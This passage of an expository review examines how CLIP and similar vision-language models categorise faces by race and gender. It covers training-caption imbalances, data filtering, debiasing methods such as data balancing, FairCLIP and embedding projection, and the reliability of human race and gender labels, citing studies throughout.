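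OpenAI has not released CLIP's training captions, but captions written by another model, BLIP, mention race unevenly. When Wolfe and Caliskan had BLIP caption the Chicago portraits, it mentioned race for up to 36% of Asian people, up to 18% of Black people, and no White people. A model trained on web captions could have learned this pattern from them, though BLIP is a different model from CLIP and was trained on different data.

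The differences between groups also fit poorly with the idea that the model learned a social hierarchy. Wolfe and colleagues measured whether each face was closer to 25 unpleasant words, such as "filth" and "prison", or to 25 pleasant ones. Among women, faces more similar to the Black caption tended to be closer to the unpleasant words (a correlation of 0.41), and faces more similar to the Asian caption tended to be closer to the pleasant words (−0.22). Similarity to the Latina caption had almost no correlation with either (0.05). If a group's low status made the model more likely to assign mixed faces to it, the Black–White series should have leaned furthest toward the minority label and the Asian–White series least, but the order was reversed. Pleasantness is only a rough stand-in for social status, but the disturbing association between Black faces and unpleasant words does not seem to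 cause the lopsided boundary.

The researchers also added the captions "multiracial", "biracial" and "mixed race". On average, "mixed race" fitted the intermediate Black–White male faces better than either "Black" or "White" did. People similarly tend toward hypodescent in quick judgements but acknowledge mixed identities when they have the option. Oddly, though, CLIP's score for "mixed race" was highest near the Black portrait and fell toward the White one, much like the score for "Black", instead of peaking at the halfway face.

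A weak White caption doesn't by itself explain why only the women's series leaned so heavily, because the captions for women and men were the same apart from "Latina" and "Latino". Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, report that "Black women" is more common than "White women" in Google's record of English books, whereas "White men" is far more common than "Black men" or "Asian men". If web captions follow the same pattern, CLIP would have learned to associate "white" with pictures of men better than with pictures of women, and its boundary would be more lopsided for women. This is speculative, because the counts come from books rather than captions and the morphing test used the word "person".

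Several experiments could separate the explanations. One would look at the shape of the minority caption's score along the series. A one-drop rule implies that the score stays high well past the midpoint and drops only when the face is almost entirely White. If captions are to blame, it should fall steadily, with the height of the White line deciding where the two cross. (This assumes that the generator's halfway face really looks halfway, which people could judge.)

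Another experiment would leave out White faces and morph Black portraits into Asian ones. If CLIP has learned a racial hierarchy, it would tend to assign the blended faces to the lower-status group, whereas the caption explanation predicts that it would favor whichever label it has learned to match more strongly. The most direct test would be to train two models on the same pictures, adding "white" to one model's captions as often as they name other races. If the lopsided boundary disappeared in that model, the word's absence from the original captions would be the cause.

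Even then, the result would have a social origin, because people leave whiteness unmentioned when they treat it as normal, and the model learns from their captions. But the published evidence on the boundary fits a model that has learned little about the word "white" better than one that has learned to rank people.

### What CLIP associates with combinations of race and gender

A category also includes what the model associates with it, and those associations can be specific to a combination of race and gender. In *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make matching pictures of people in 261 occupations. Each set had twelve pictures of the same scene, one for each combination of six races and two genders, with as little else changed as possible. For each occupation, they then searched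 the pictures with a neutral caption and looked at the top twelve results.

For "doctor", CLIP returned women of most races in equal numbers, but the only men it returned were White. A count by gender alone would have shown a skew toward women, but not the absence of men from five of the six racial groups. Of two similar models, SLIP strongly favoured White men and ALIP favoured Indian and Middle Eastern men.

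The researchers present this example as a case study, and it covers one occupation and twelve pictures. They had also used CLIP to filter the generated images, so the model being tested affected which pictures were in the test. Across all occupations, CLIP's results were on average less skewed than those of the other two models. But the skew between men and women still depended on race. For CLIP, it was largest among pictures of Middle Eastern people and smallest among pictures of Black people.

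Real photographs give similar results. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* describes a search of FairFace with a CLIP-type model trained on LAION-2B. More than half of the 100 best matches for "homemaker" were Indian women, who make up about one in fourteen faces in the set, so the model's association with the word involves race as well as gender. The matches for "CEO" were mainly White men.

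The generated portraits that Hausladen and colleagues used allow closer control, because race, gender, age, smile, lighting and pose vary separately. The researchers scored each portrait by its similarity to adjectives from social psychology, such as "friendly", "competent" and "dishonest", minus its similarity to the plain caption. Frowning Black women had the lowest scores of any group on seven of the eight scales. As their smiles widened, their competence scores rose steeply and ended up the highest of any group.

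Changing the expression on Black women's faces altered their scores by an unusual amount, but this does not show that CLIP associates Black women with negative traits, because the frowning faces also scored low on negative traits such as dishonesty. The researchers also found distinctive trends with age for Black women, but these did not appear in FairFace or UTKFace. They argue that uncontrolled differences between real photographs hide the trends, which is reasonable, since smiling changed the scores more than age did and lighting changed them about as much. But the trends could also be an artefact of the generated faces, whose backgrounds, for example, differed slightly in brightness between races.

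### Do associations in the embeddings affect results?

Many of these measurements concern distances between embeddings, which users don't see. Ghate and colleagues tested whether these distances predict search results. They took 1,000 images, based on the Chicago portraits, for each of six groups (Asian, Black and White men and women) and measured how much closer each image was to 25 pleasant words than to 25 unpleasant ones. They then used each image to search about 20,000 short sentences, such as "This is the word happy", and averaged how pleasant people had rated the words in the top 500 results. The rank correlation between the two scores shows how well the embedding predicts the search results.

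The correlation averaged 0.83 across 114 such analyses of two versions of CLIP and the model BLIP-2. Part of this correlation arises because both scores are calculated from the same cosine similarities. Earlier studies that found weak links had trained the models further for a particular task, which can change their associations. Zero-shot use involves no further training, so a skew in the embeddings passes more or less directly into the results. The researchers call this "propagation" but acknowledge that their design doesn't fully establish cause and effect.

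In the same study, images and labels for Black women had the most unpleasant associations of the six groups, with a standardised score of −1.43. Black men followed at −1.31, White men and women were both near 0.45, and Asian women had the most pleasant associations, at 1.21.

The correlation varied by group. When Ghate and colleagues used group labels to search for pictures with BLIP-2, it was 0.86 for Black women and 0.53 for White women. They suggest that writers usually say "women" when they mean White women, so the models learn "White women" poorly as a label. The same explanation fits CLIP's weak White caption, a result from a different test and partly a different model.

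### What accuracy can reveal about a category

High accuracy shows that a model's captions and embeddings together separate people much as FairFace's crowd workers did. It doesn't show how the model treats the groups it has separated. Consider two faces with these similarities (the numbers are invented):

| Caption | White man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a white person" | 0.262 | 0.235 |
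| "a photo of a Black person" | 0.240 | 0.285 |
| "a photo of a person" | 0.264 | 0.260 |

With only the first two captions, CLIP labels both people correctly. When the third, plain caption is added, it labels the man a person and the woman a Black person. Accuracy tests normally omit the plain caption, so they would not show this difference.

Similarly, CLIP identified the gender of Black women about as accurately as that of other groups in OpenAI's test, but the most unpleasant associations that Ghate and colleagues found were with Black women. A model must tell groups apart to some degree to treat them differently. For example, it could return mostly Indian women for "homemaker" only if images of them had different embeddings from images of other people.

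Low accuracy can also have different causes. OpenAI's accuracy figure for White faces doesn't show which labels the misclassified faces received. If most were labeled "Latino" or "Middle Eastern", CLIP's White category would be narrower than the crowd workers'. If the errors were spread across all six other races, the more likely cause would be a caption that matches White faces poorly.

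## Where do these categories come from, and can they be removed?

CLIP's weak association between the word "white" and people probably comes from its training captions. Researchers outside OpenAI can't check this directly because the company has never released the captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes only briefly how they were collected. OpenAI searched public internet sources for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms. The list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. OpenAI then added pairs of words that often occur together, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and any missing entries from WordNet, a database of English words.

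OpenAI kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs per term. With 400 million pairs, the average was about 800 per term, so the limit could have affected at most 4% of the terms. It stopped very common words from dominating the dataset, but it did not control who appeared in the pictures or how the captions described them. OpenAI calls the pairs unfiltered and uncurated. CLIP's categories therefore come from whatever people had written next to pictures, mostly in English, on subjects that English Wikipedia covers.

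### Who appears in LAION-400M?

The best public substitute is LAION-400M, which other teams have used to train CLIP-type models. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, researchers labelled the people in a copy that still contained about 376 million of the original pairs. They worked in four steps:

1. A detection program drew boxes around 277 million people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 199,931,986 people in about 108 million images.
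2. Three models that answer questions about pictures labelled samples of these people, 3 million for gender and 7 million for race. For the race sample, the researchers picked images whose captions contained words linked to a group, such as the names of countries.
3. The researchers kept examples on which the models agreed.
4. They used these examples to train SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, which then labelled everyone. It could also answer "unclear".

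SigLIP labelled about 42% of the people as men and 35% as women. It labelled about 28% as White, roughly four times the share it labelled as Black, the next largest group. It labelled race as unclear for more than half, so people labelled White made up more than half of those given a specific race.

The labels came from SigLIP, a model of the kind under study, so they may share its errors. The 87.4% accuracy reported for the race labels measures agreement with the three other models, not with people. Two human annotators checked 648 images. They never gave a person the opposite gender from SigLIP's label, but SigLIP sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. On race, the annotators agreed with SigLIP almost as often as with each other.

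A smaller dataset with human labels shows a similar imbalance. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers labelled 35,347 image regions, each showing one person, from Google Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million image-text pairs from the web. They labelled 62.5% of the regions White and 63.6% male. They labelled 13,651 regions as White men and 823 as Black women, a ratio of almost 17 to 1.

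The LAION-400M captions also link some groups to crime. The researchers took 63 crime-related words and compared the people in the matching images with those in the whole dataset. Middle Eastern people appeared about three times as often as expected, Black people 51% more often, and White and East Asian people 22% less often. These figures don't directly predict a model's labels. OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on different data, gave crime-related labels most often to White faces, though this result depended on the list of labels.

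### How much of a model's gender bias can captions predict?

With every person labelled, the researchers could compare the training data with the models trained on it. They used 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the images whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share of these that showed women.

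They then measured how strongly a model associated the same word with women. Let $\bar{s}_W(c)$ be the average cosine similarity between the word $c$ and a set of pictures of women, $\bar{s}_M(c)$ the same average for pictures of men, and $\sigma(c)$ the standard deviation of the similarities across all the pictures. The score is

$$d(c) = \frac{\bar{s}_W(c) - \bar{s}_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

The numerator is positive if the word lies closer to the pictures of women. Dividing by $\sigma(c)$ puts all words on one scale.

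A straight line through the 2,261 points accounted for 71% of the variation in the model's scores when the pictures came from LAION-400M, and for 57% and 64% with two outside sets of pictures. The pattern held across twelve CLIP models and two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, where the figures were 63% and 64%. The researchers therefore say that direct co-occurrence predicts 60 to 70% of gender bias.

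The percentage describes differences between words. If captions pair "sailor" with men more often than they pair "client" with men, the model usually associates "sailor" with men more strongly too. The fit doesn't show that captions cause 60 to 70% of the bias, because the researchers did not retrain a model on changed captions. It also doesn't show whether models exaggerate what they learn, because the points could lie on a perfect line even if every association were twice as strong in the model as in the data.

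SigLIP's reliance on clothing could also inflate the correlation. If SigLIP labels a half-hidden figure in overalls as a man, and CLIP also associates overalls with men, the two measurements will agree whether or not the figure is a man. The human check suggests such cases are too rare to explain most of the correlation.

Curved lines improved the fit by only one to three percentage points. The researchers think much of what remains unexplained comes from indirect links. For example, a word may rarely appear with pictures of men but often appear with a second word that is common alongside such pictures. Modelling these chains would take another method, which they left for later work.

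The researchers did not establish the same result for race. Too few of the words co-occurred with people who weren't White, and they call their race results inconclusive. The evidence linking captions to CLIP's racial categories is therefore less direct, such as the similarity between the White caption and the plain one.

### Using CLIP to choose the next training set

LAION-400M is also an imperfect substitute for CLIP's own data because its makers used CLIP to decide which image-caption pairs to keep. This filter removes many useless captions, such as file names, but it can also pass on CLIP's associations. Suppose a picture of a woman and a picture of a man both have the caption "a nurse at work", and CLIP gives the woman's picture a similarity score of 0.25 and the man's 0.24 (invented numbers). With a cut-off of 0.243, only the woman's picture is kept, so a model trained on the filtered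 data will be trained on a smaller share of male nurses than the web contains.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, tested what such a filter removes. They applied the version used in *DataComp*, which keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs, to 12.8 million pairs from that project's raw web data. They ran Amazon's face-analysis program on a sample of 100,000 images and kept the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face. The program labelled 42.1% more of these images male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more after, so the male share rose from about 59% to 62%.

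A second labelling method compared CLIP's embeddings of the faces with those of the Chicago portraits. It gave a smaller imbalance in the same direction, with the filter keeping 28% of the images labelled male and 25% of those labelled female.

The filter removed the largest share of images labelled Asian, followed by White, Latino and Black, so it did not simply favour the White majority. White people made up 66.8% before filtering and were still the majority afterwards. But these race labels came from CLIP's own embeddings, so the removal rates measure how the filter treats faces that CLIP places near a group, which may differ from how it treats the group's members.

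Some of the filter's clearest effects were on the text. It kept 48% of English captions, which raised their share of the data from 36% to about 57%. It was more likely to remove captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" than those with other identity terms. Captions with the word "person" were more likely to pass if they also contained words for men than words for women.

Hong and colleagues had to leave "white" and "black" out of the comparison of identity terms because captions with those words overwhelmingly described clothes. This may be one reason "white" works poorly as a label for people, but it can't explain why "Black" works better.

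The study also doesn't prove that how CLIP represents a group caused each difference. For example, some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, which should pass the filter. Hong and colleagues measured the filtered data but did not train models on it, so the effect on later models is an inference.

### Balancing the training data

If a model learns from captions to associate pilots with men, an obvious remedy is to change how often the two occur together in the training data. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *CLIP the Bias*, training more than 150 models. They assigned each image-text pair a probability of being kept, chosen so that men and women appeared equally often overall and no listed occupation was more common with one gender than the other. This removed about 10% of the pairs.

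They distinguished two kinds of bias. One is a default, such as preferring "man" to "woman" for a picture that shows no evidence of gender. The other is an association, such as linking nurses with women. Balanced data reduced both. Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training had a large effect on the default. Associations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, so a short correction at the end did less to reduce them.

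To test associations in a SigLIP model, the team drew one picture of a man and one of a woman at random and had the model choose which better matched an occupation. A score of zero means that it chose each gender equally often. The table shows the score for the most skewed occupation:

| Test set | Ordinary data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (people in everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

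On FairFace, the model chose the favoured gender about 65% of the time, down from about 69%. That is a modest improvement, given that the researchers had tried to remove the association from the data. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

Indirect links like those suspected in LAION-400M may partly explain the modest gain. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of a pilot's cockpit, which looks like machinery. If other captions link machinery with men, the model may still link pilots with men. They also tried balancing related words such as "computer" and "briefcase". This helped with the default but made the occupation results worse, probably because the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

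After balancing, the models could still tell "man" from "woman", with no statistically significant change in this ability on the three test sets. The team wanted this result because a model that can't distinguish men from women can't distinguish "father" from "mother". They conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough on its own. They tested only gender, so the results don't show what balancing would do for race.

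### Penalising differences between groups

A team can also train a finished model further with a penalty for treating groups differently. FairCLIP, a 2024 method, scores how well images match their own captions, then penalises the distance between each group's distribution of scores and the overall distribution. Its inventors reported that it made CLIP fairer and more accurate at detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, from scans.

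*On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* could not confirm this in 2025. The penalty worked as designed, and when training targeted race, the measured distance for Asian patients fell from about 3,100 to 29. But FairCLIP scored 66.3 on the usual accuracy scale for such tests, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while CLIP scored 70.1 after ordinary training on the same scans. The gap between racial groups in how often the model predicted glaucoma was 11.8 points with FairCLIP and 8.8 without it, though results varied so much between runs that this difference may be chance. FairCLIP had smaller gaps than CLIP for ethnicity and language, but those differences may also be chance.

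The published code also differed from the published method. For example, it calculated similarity differently, and the inventors had used the test data to choose their best model, which tends to inflate the result. The 2025 team wrote a version that followed the description, but it did not reliably improve fairness or accuracy either. In a gender test on FairFace, the model scored 98.12 with ordinary training and 98.17 with the race penalty.

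A likely reason is that the penalty makes scans match their own medical notes about equally well in every group, while the diagnosis depends on whether a scan matches "glaucoma" better than "non-glaucoma". That difference can remain unequal across groups.

### Projecting a direction out of the embeddings

Another approach leaves the model alone and edits its output. If a linear probe can read gender from an embedding, its weights define a direction in the embedding space along which women and men tend to differ. Let $u$ be that direction, scaled to length 1. For an image embedding $x$, the product $x \cdot u$ measures how far $x$ extends along it, and subtracting that part gives

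$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

All the edited embeddings now have the same value, zero, along $u$, so that probe can no longer separate them. But a new probe may find another direction that also works. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, therefore repeat the process, training a new probe on what remains each time. With the directions as the rows of a matrix $U$, at right angles to one another, the formula becomes

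$$x' = x\,(I - U^{\top}U)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $x$ unchanged. Their method then adds the same neutral vector to every embedding, which can't reveal anyone's group.

They tested it on CLIP's embeddings of FairFace by training fresh linear probes afterwards:

| Directions removed | Race, after removing race | Gender, after removing gender | Gender, after removing race |
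|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| 1 | 71.5% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 67.7% | 94.7% |
| 10 | 19.1% | 59.3% | 68.3% |
| Guessing | 14.3% | 50% | 50% |

Removing one direction had almost no effect, so neither race nor gender is stored in a single direction. Removing five made race hard to predict but did not affect gender. Removing ten reduced the accuracy of predicting race to near chance, but it also destroyed much of the information about gender, because the later directions carry information about both.

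These large drops led to much smaller changes in the model's predictions. In a test with 52 occupations, how often CLIP predicted each occupation differed between groups by an average of 11.6 points. Removing five directions cut this gap to 9.9 points, a 14% reduction. An older method, which overwrites 100 of the 512 numbers in each embedding, cut the gap by 12.5%, even though a probe could still predict gender with 94% accuracy. The difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. Some of the gap may also reflect accurate predictions, since a perfect classifier will predict "soldier" more often for men if the photographs show more male than female soldiers.

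Projection does preserve most of CLIP's accuracy on other tasks. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* tested a related projection called fair PCA and found that it reduced both gender and race disparities. Removing gender left CLIP's ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 63.8%, and removing race lowered it to 63.5%. Deleting the half of the embedding most closely tied to gender, rather than using projection, lowered accuracy to 40.3%.

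### Can gender still be predicted afterwards?

Zhao and colleagues used linear probes, which can separate groups only with a flat boundary. Suppose the embeddings of women form a cluster and those of men form a ring around it. The two groups have the same average, and no straight line separates them, but a circle does. A linear probe would detect little about gender, although the embeddings still contain that information.

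Separating out gender information can shrink the gap between a classifier's results for men and women without closing it. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on top of CLIP's image embeddings to divide its output into two parts. One part collects information about gender, and the classifier uses only the other. When the task was to predict whether people in celebrity photographs were young, the gap between men and women in how often the answer was "young" fell from 21.4 to 9.1 points. The main accuracy score fell from 96.5 to 93.1.

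Across four such tasks, a linear probe predicted gender from the supposedly fair part with only 50% to 64% accuracy, but a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, reached 89% to 97%. The method had made gender harder for a simple classifier to use, but had not removed it. The same may be true of the projected embeddings, since the 19.1% score for race shows only that a linear classifier can't easily predict race from them.

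FairSplit also loses CLIP's zero-shot ability, so a user needs labelled examples for each new task. The training also needs gender labels. In a separate test on another network, getting 30% of these labels wrong eliminated the gain in fairness, which is a concern if the labels come from another model.

Changing the network itself can move a bias instead of removing it. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) identified four small components, called attention heads, that carried gender information in ViT-L/14. Switching them off reduced gender bias across 42 occupations and slightly improved accuracy, but the bias for "nurse" grew as the bias for "doctor" fell. The same approach worked less well for age, which seems to be spread more widely through the network.

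Complete removal would have a cost even if someone achieved it. Suppose 60% of the women in a set of photographs wear a necklace and 20% of the men do. A classifier that has no information about gender, direct or indirect, must answer "necklace" equally often for both groups, so it must make mistakes. A theorem that Shkabrii and colleagues cite makes this exact. If $\Delta\pi$ is the true difference between the groups, $\Delta_{DP}$ the difference in the classifier's answers, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ its error rates on the two groups, then

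$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \geq \Delta\pi - \Delta_{DP}$$

If the answers are equal, the two error rates in the necklace example add up to at least 40 percentage points, which is too high for finding necklaces. Such errors matter less where the labels reflect prejudice, because there is then no merit in reproducing them accurately.

For image search, one of the most effective remedies in the 2023 comparison that included fair PCA was much simpler. The researchers searched for "a photo of a doctor" twice, adding "female" the first time and "male" the second, and took half the results from each. They did the same with race. This gave balanced results without changing the model, but it works only if CLIP can still recognise the categories that the other methods try to remove.

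## Can a photograph show a person's race or gender?

On FairFace, CLIP's label counts as correct when it matches the one crowd workers chose by looking at the photograph. The person pictured might have given a different answer. If the workers labeled a trans man as a woman, CLIP is marked right for answering "woman" and wrong for answering "man".

### Identity, perception and measurable features

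A race label can record how a person identifies, how other people see that person, or a physical feature such as skin tone. These can differ without anyone being mistaken. For example, a woman from Lima whose grandparents came from Japan may call herself Latina, while strangers in New York may take her for East Asian. Her skin lightness, measured with a colour meter, would be compatible with either label.

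Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, adapt a finer division from the sociologist Wendy Roth and match each kind of record to the questions it suits:

| What the label records | Usual way to measure it | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity in the person's own words | Open question | Voting, attitudes, social networks |
| Category the person ticks on a form | Closed question | Population change, rates of illness |
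| Race that others perceive | An observer's judgement | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice |
| Race the person thinks others perceive | Question about how most people see them | Perceived discrimination |
| Physical appearance | Skin colour, hair texture, facial features | Much the same as perceived race |

Perceived race can also depend on an accent or a surname, which a photograph doesn't contain.

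Official statistics have used more than one of these measures. US census interviewers judged people's race until 1960, when the census began asking people to identify their own. Hanna and colleagues cite health studies in which people's own answers differed from their medical records, interviewers' notes or death certificates, but give no rates. Researchers don't always know which measure they have. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared how COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, scored Black and White defendants in a Florida county. A ProPublica reporter later told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people's race.

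Self-identification is the best evidence of identity, but it can change. Hanna and colleagues describe survey research in which people sometimes moved to a "darker" category after losing a job or going to prison, and to a "lighter" one after their income rose.

Photographs are a poor measure of skin tone, even though skin tone sounds more objective than race or gender. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) compared colour meter readings with photographs of the same people. The meter readings formed two distinct peaks, one for people who identified as Black and one for people who identified as White. In the photographs, the two groups overlapped heavily, and the lightness of one person's face often varied more between pictures than it differed between the groups.

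Human ratings of skin tone depend on the rater. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024), White people rating their own skin chose lighter values than Black people with the same measured skin lightness. The difference was equivalent to 4.7 to 8.6 points on a 100-point lightness scale, depending on the rating scale. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026) cites a similar result from interviews in the early 1990s, in which White interviewers recorded African American respondents' skin as darker than African American interviewers did.

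### How far do observers agree?

FairFace's labels record what Kärkkäinen and Joo call "physical race", as judged by annotators. Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the faces that annotators disagreed about most, and rechecked those where a model's prediction differed from the annotators' label. Any label that changed during this check probably changed to match the model's prediction. The check could therefore replace an unusual but reasonable judgement with the usual one, which would make the labels easier for another model to reproduce.

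To measure how much observers agree, researchers often use *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two people label gender at random, each choosing "male" half the time, they will agree on about half the faces. If they instead agree on 90%, kappa is $(0.9-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.8$.

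For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, two people labelled the race or ethnicity of the main person in 648 images, choosing from seven groups or "unclear". Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between each person and the study's classifier. If all eight answers were used equally often, chance agreement would be 12.5%. The two people would then have agreed on about 70% of the images, and each would have agreed with the classifier on about 68% on average.

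The annotators disagreed mainly over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. They also disagreed over who was Black or Latino, and who was Middle Eastern or South Asian. Some of the errors that Atabuzzaman and Thomas found in newer models involve the same groups. LLaVA-1.5 labelled 45% of Middle Eastern faces White, which may partly reflect this human disagreement. The annotators' disagreements do not account for LaViDa-Dream labelling 63% of Latino faces East Asian.

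Garcia and colleagues had three crowd workers label each person in their images, using FairFace's seven races plus "other" and "unsure":

| Attribute | All three agreed | At least two agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (man or woman) | 92.5% | 99.6% | 0.89 |
| Race or ethnicity | 50.9% | 90.1% | 0.41 |
| Skin tone, six types | 27.1% | 86.3% | 0.24 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 80.0% | 99.4% | 0.59 |

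Under FairFace's two-out-of-three rule, about 39% of the people in this study would have received a race label that one of the three workers disagreed with, and the final dataset would not show that disagreement.

These figures also give a rough human benchmark for CLIP. Leaving out people for whom there was no majority label, the average worker agreed with the majority 97.6% of the time on gender and 85.5% on race. Both scores are somewhat inflated because each worker's own vote counted toward the majority. CLIP's 97% on FairFace gender is close to the human score, and a much lower error rate would be hard to interpret. On race, the best seven-way result in the comparison by AlDahoul and colleagues was 75.7%, so the models probably still have room to improve. Neither comparison is exact, because the photographs differ.

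Observers with similar backgrounds may agree more than a mixed group would. About three-quarters of the workers in Garcia and colleagues' survey were from the United States, and only 14% reported one of the three darker skin types. The researchers suspect that this raised agreement on ethnicity. *VALID* (2023), a study of computer-generated avatars, found such an effect among Hispanic participants, who recognised 75.0% of the avatars designed to look Hispanic, compared with 54.5% for other participants. Nearly all the Asian, Black and White avatars had recognition rates above 90%, whatever the participants' race. The avatars had no identity of their own, so the scores measure agreement with the designers.

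Even perfect agreement would not make a label a correct record of someone's identity. Three workers could all see the woman from Lima as East Asian, giving a kappa of 1, even though she would reject that label.

### Who fits the seven races?

FairFace defines race by physical traits and ethnicity by cultural similarities. It notes that Asian immigrants in Latin America can be Latino by ethnicity, yet it treats Latino as a race that annotators can see in a face. An annotator limited to one label must then choose between East Asian and Latino for an Asian Latino person. US federal standards allow both answers. The 1997 standards separated Latino ethnicity from race and let people report more than one race. A 2024 revision combined race and ethnicity in a single question, which still allows several answers.

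FairFace has no label for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, so anyone from these groups who appears in the photographs must either get another group's label or be left out of the dataset. People of mixed ancestry must also get a single label.

FairFace is more open about its choices than most collections. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases used in facial analysis. Most did not give a source for their race and gender categories or describe how they were assigned. The databases had no consistent scheme for race but repeatedly used "male" and "female" for gender. The researchers object that this presents a contested decision as a fact about the pictures.

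The same racial category can have different boundaries in different face databases. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this with FairFace and three other collections. They trained one classifier on each, using four categories that all of them shared: Black, White, Asian and South Asian. The classifiers were right for 81% to 93% of new faces from their own collection, but averaged only 72% to 81% on the other three. Guessing among four categories would give 25%, so the categories clearly have a common core.

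Part of the drop could have come from unfamiliar kinds of faces. Khan and Fu therefore split each collection into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Classifiers trained on thirds of the same collection usually agreed more than classifiers trained on different whole collections, despite having much less data. On FairFace's faces, for instance, the average kappa was 0.60 within a collection and 0.55 across collections. Khan and Fu conclude that the collections follow different rules for assigning race. But photographs from one collection also resemble each other in other ways, which could explain some of the extra agreement.

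The classifiers agreed most about faces labelled Black (an average kappa of 0.78) and least about faces labelled White (0.62). FairFace's White faces had the lowest kappa of any category in any collection, at 0.44. This suggests that FairFace's White category may have unusual boundaries, which could be another reason why zero-shot CLIP labelled only 58.3% of the faces in it correctly. A linear probe would do better because it learns those boundaries from examples.

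Khan and Fu then collected a small set of photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two for each category. The table gives the classifiers' kappa for each group:

| Category suggested by geography | More agreement | Less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| White | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| Black | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Asian | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asian | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

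Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the differences within each pair are large. Khan and Fu argue that the categories encode stereotypes. They suspect that high agreement on Black faces reflects a narrow idea of who is Black, perhaps because many of the pictures show Americans with West or Central African ancestry. A model could therefore score well on the Black faces in such a test and still do badly on photographs of Ethiopians.

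Adding categories would help some people, but it would not resolve Khan and Fu's objection that a label such as "Indian" refers both to a place and to a look, which can conflict. Someone from northeast India may be Indian by origin but look East Asian to most observers, and no single list of faces can settle whether to label that person by origin or appearance.

Measuring physical features avoids that conflict, and Hanna and colleagues welcome the use of skin type in work such as *Gender Shades*. But they warn against treating such features as race itself. Facial measurements leave out the social process in which people classify and treat each other by race, with real consequences. They also urge care with categories based on facial landmarks because of the history of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces.

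### Two labels for gender

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviews 58 papers on automatic gender recognition published between 1995 and 2017. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having two categories, 72.4% as unchangeable, and 60.3% as visible in the body. When a program in one paper labelled a face female, the researchers commented, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!", without considering that the person might be trans. Keyes also examined twelve papers that used such software to study human behaviour, mostly on social media, and none mentioned trans people.

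All three assumptions fail for some people. A list of two genders has no correct option for non-binary people, trans people's gender differs from the one others assigned them at birth, and a person's body does not always indicate their gender. Keyes cites sociological research finding that people judge each other's gender partly by clothes, posture and voice, then justify the judgement by pointing to the body. CLIP often misgendered people in FHIBE whose hair did not fit the stereotype for their pronouns, which suggests that it also relies on how people present themselves.

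To measure the errors, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, collected 2,450 Instagram photographs whose owners had described their gender in a hashtag. They ran the pictures through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft:

| Hashtag | Average accuracy | Range across the four services |
|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1–100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4–99.4% |
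| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4–94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7–76.0% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | No correct label available |

On average, the services misgendered trans men about twelve times as often as people who used #man. The zero in the last row results from the list of labels, so better face recognition would not change it. People who post under #transman may not be typical of trans men, and some people using #man may be trans, so the figures are not population estimates. They also describe commercial services from 2019, not CLIP.

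These errors would barely change the results of ordinary accuracy tests. If one man in a hundred were trans and the rates above applied, accuracy for all men would be about 97.3% instead of 97.6%. On FairFace, the errors could even raise measured accuracy, because a model is scored as correct when it repeats the crowd workers' mistakes.

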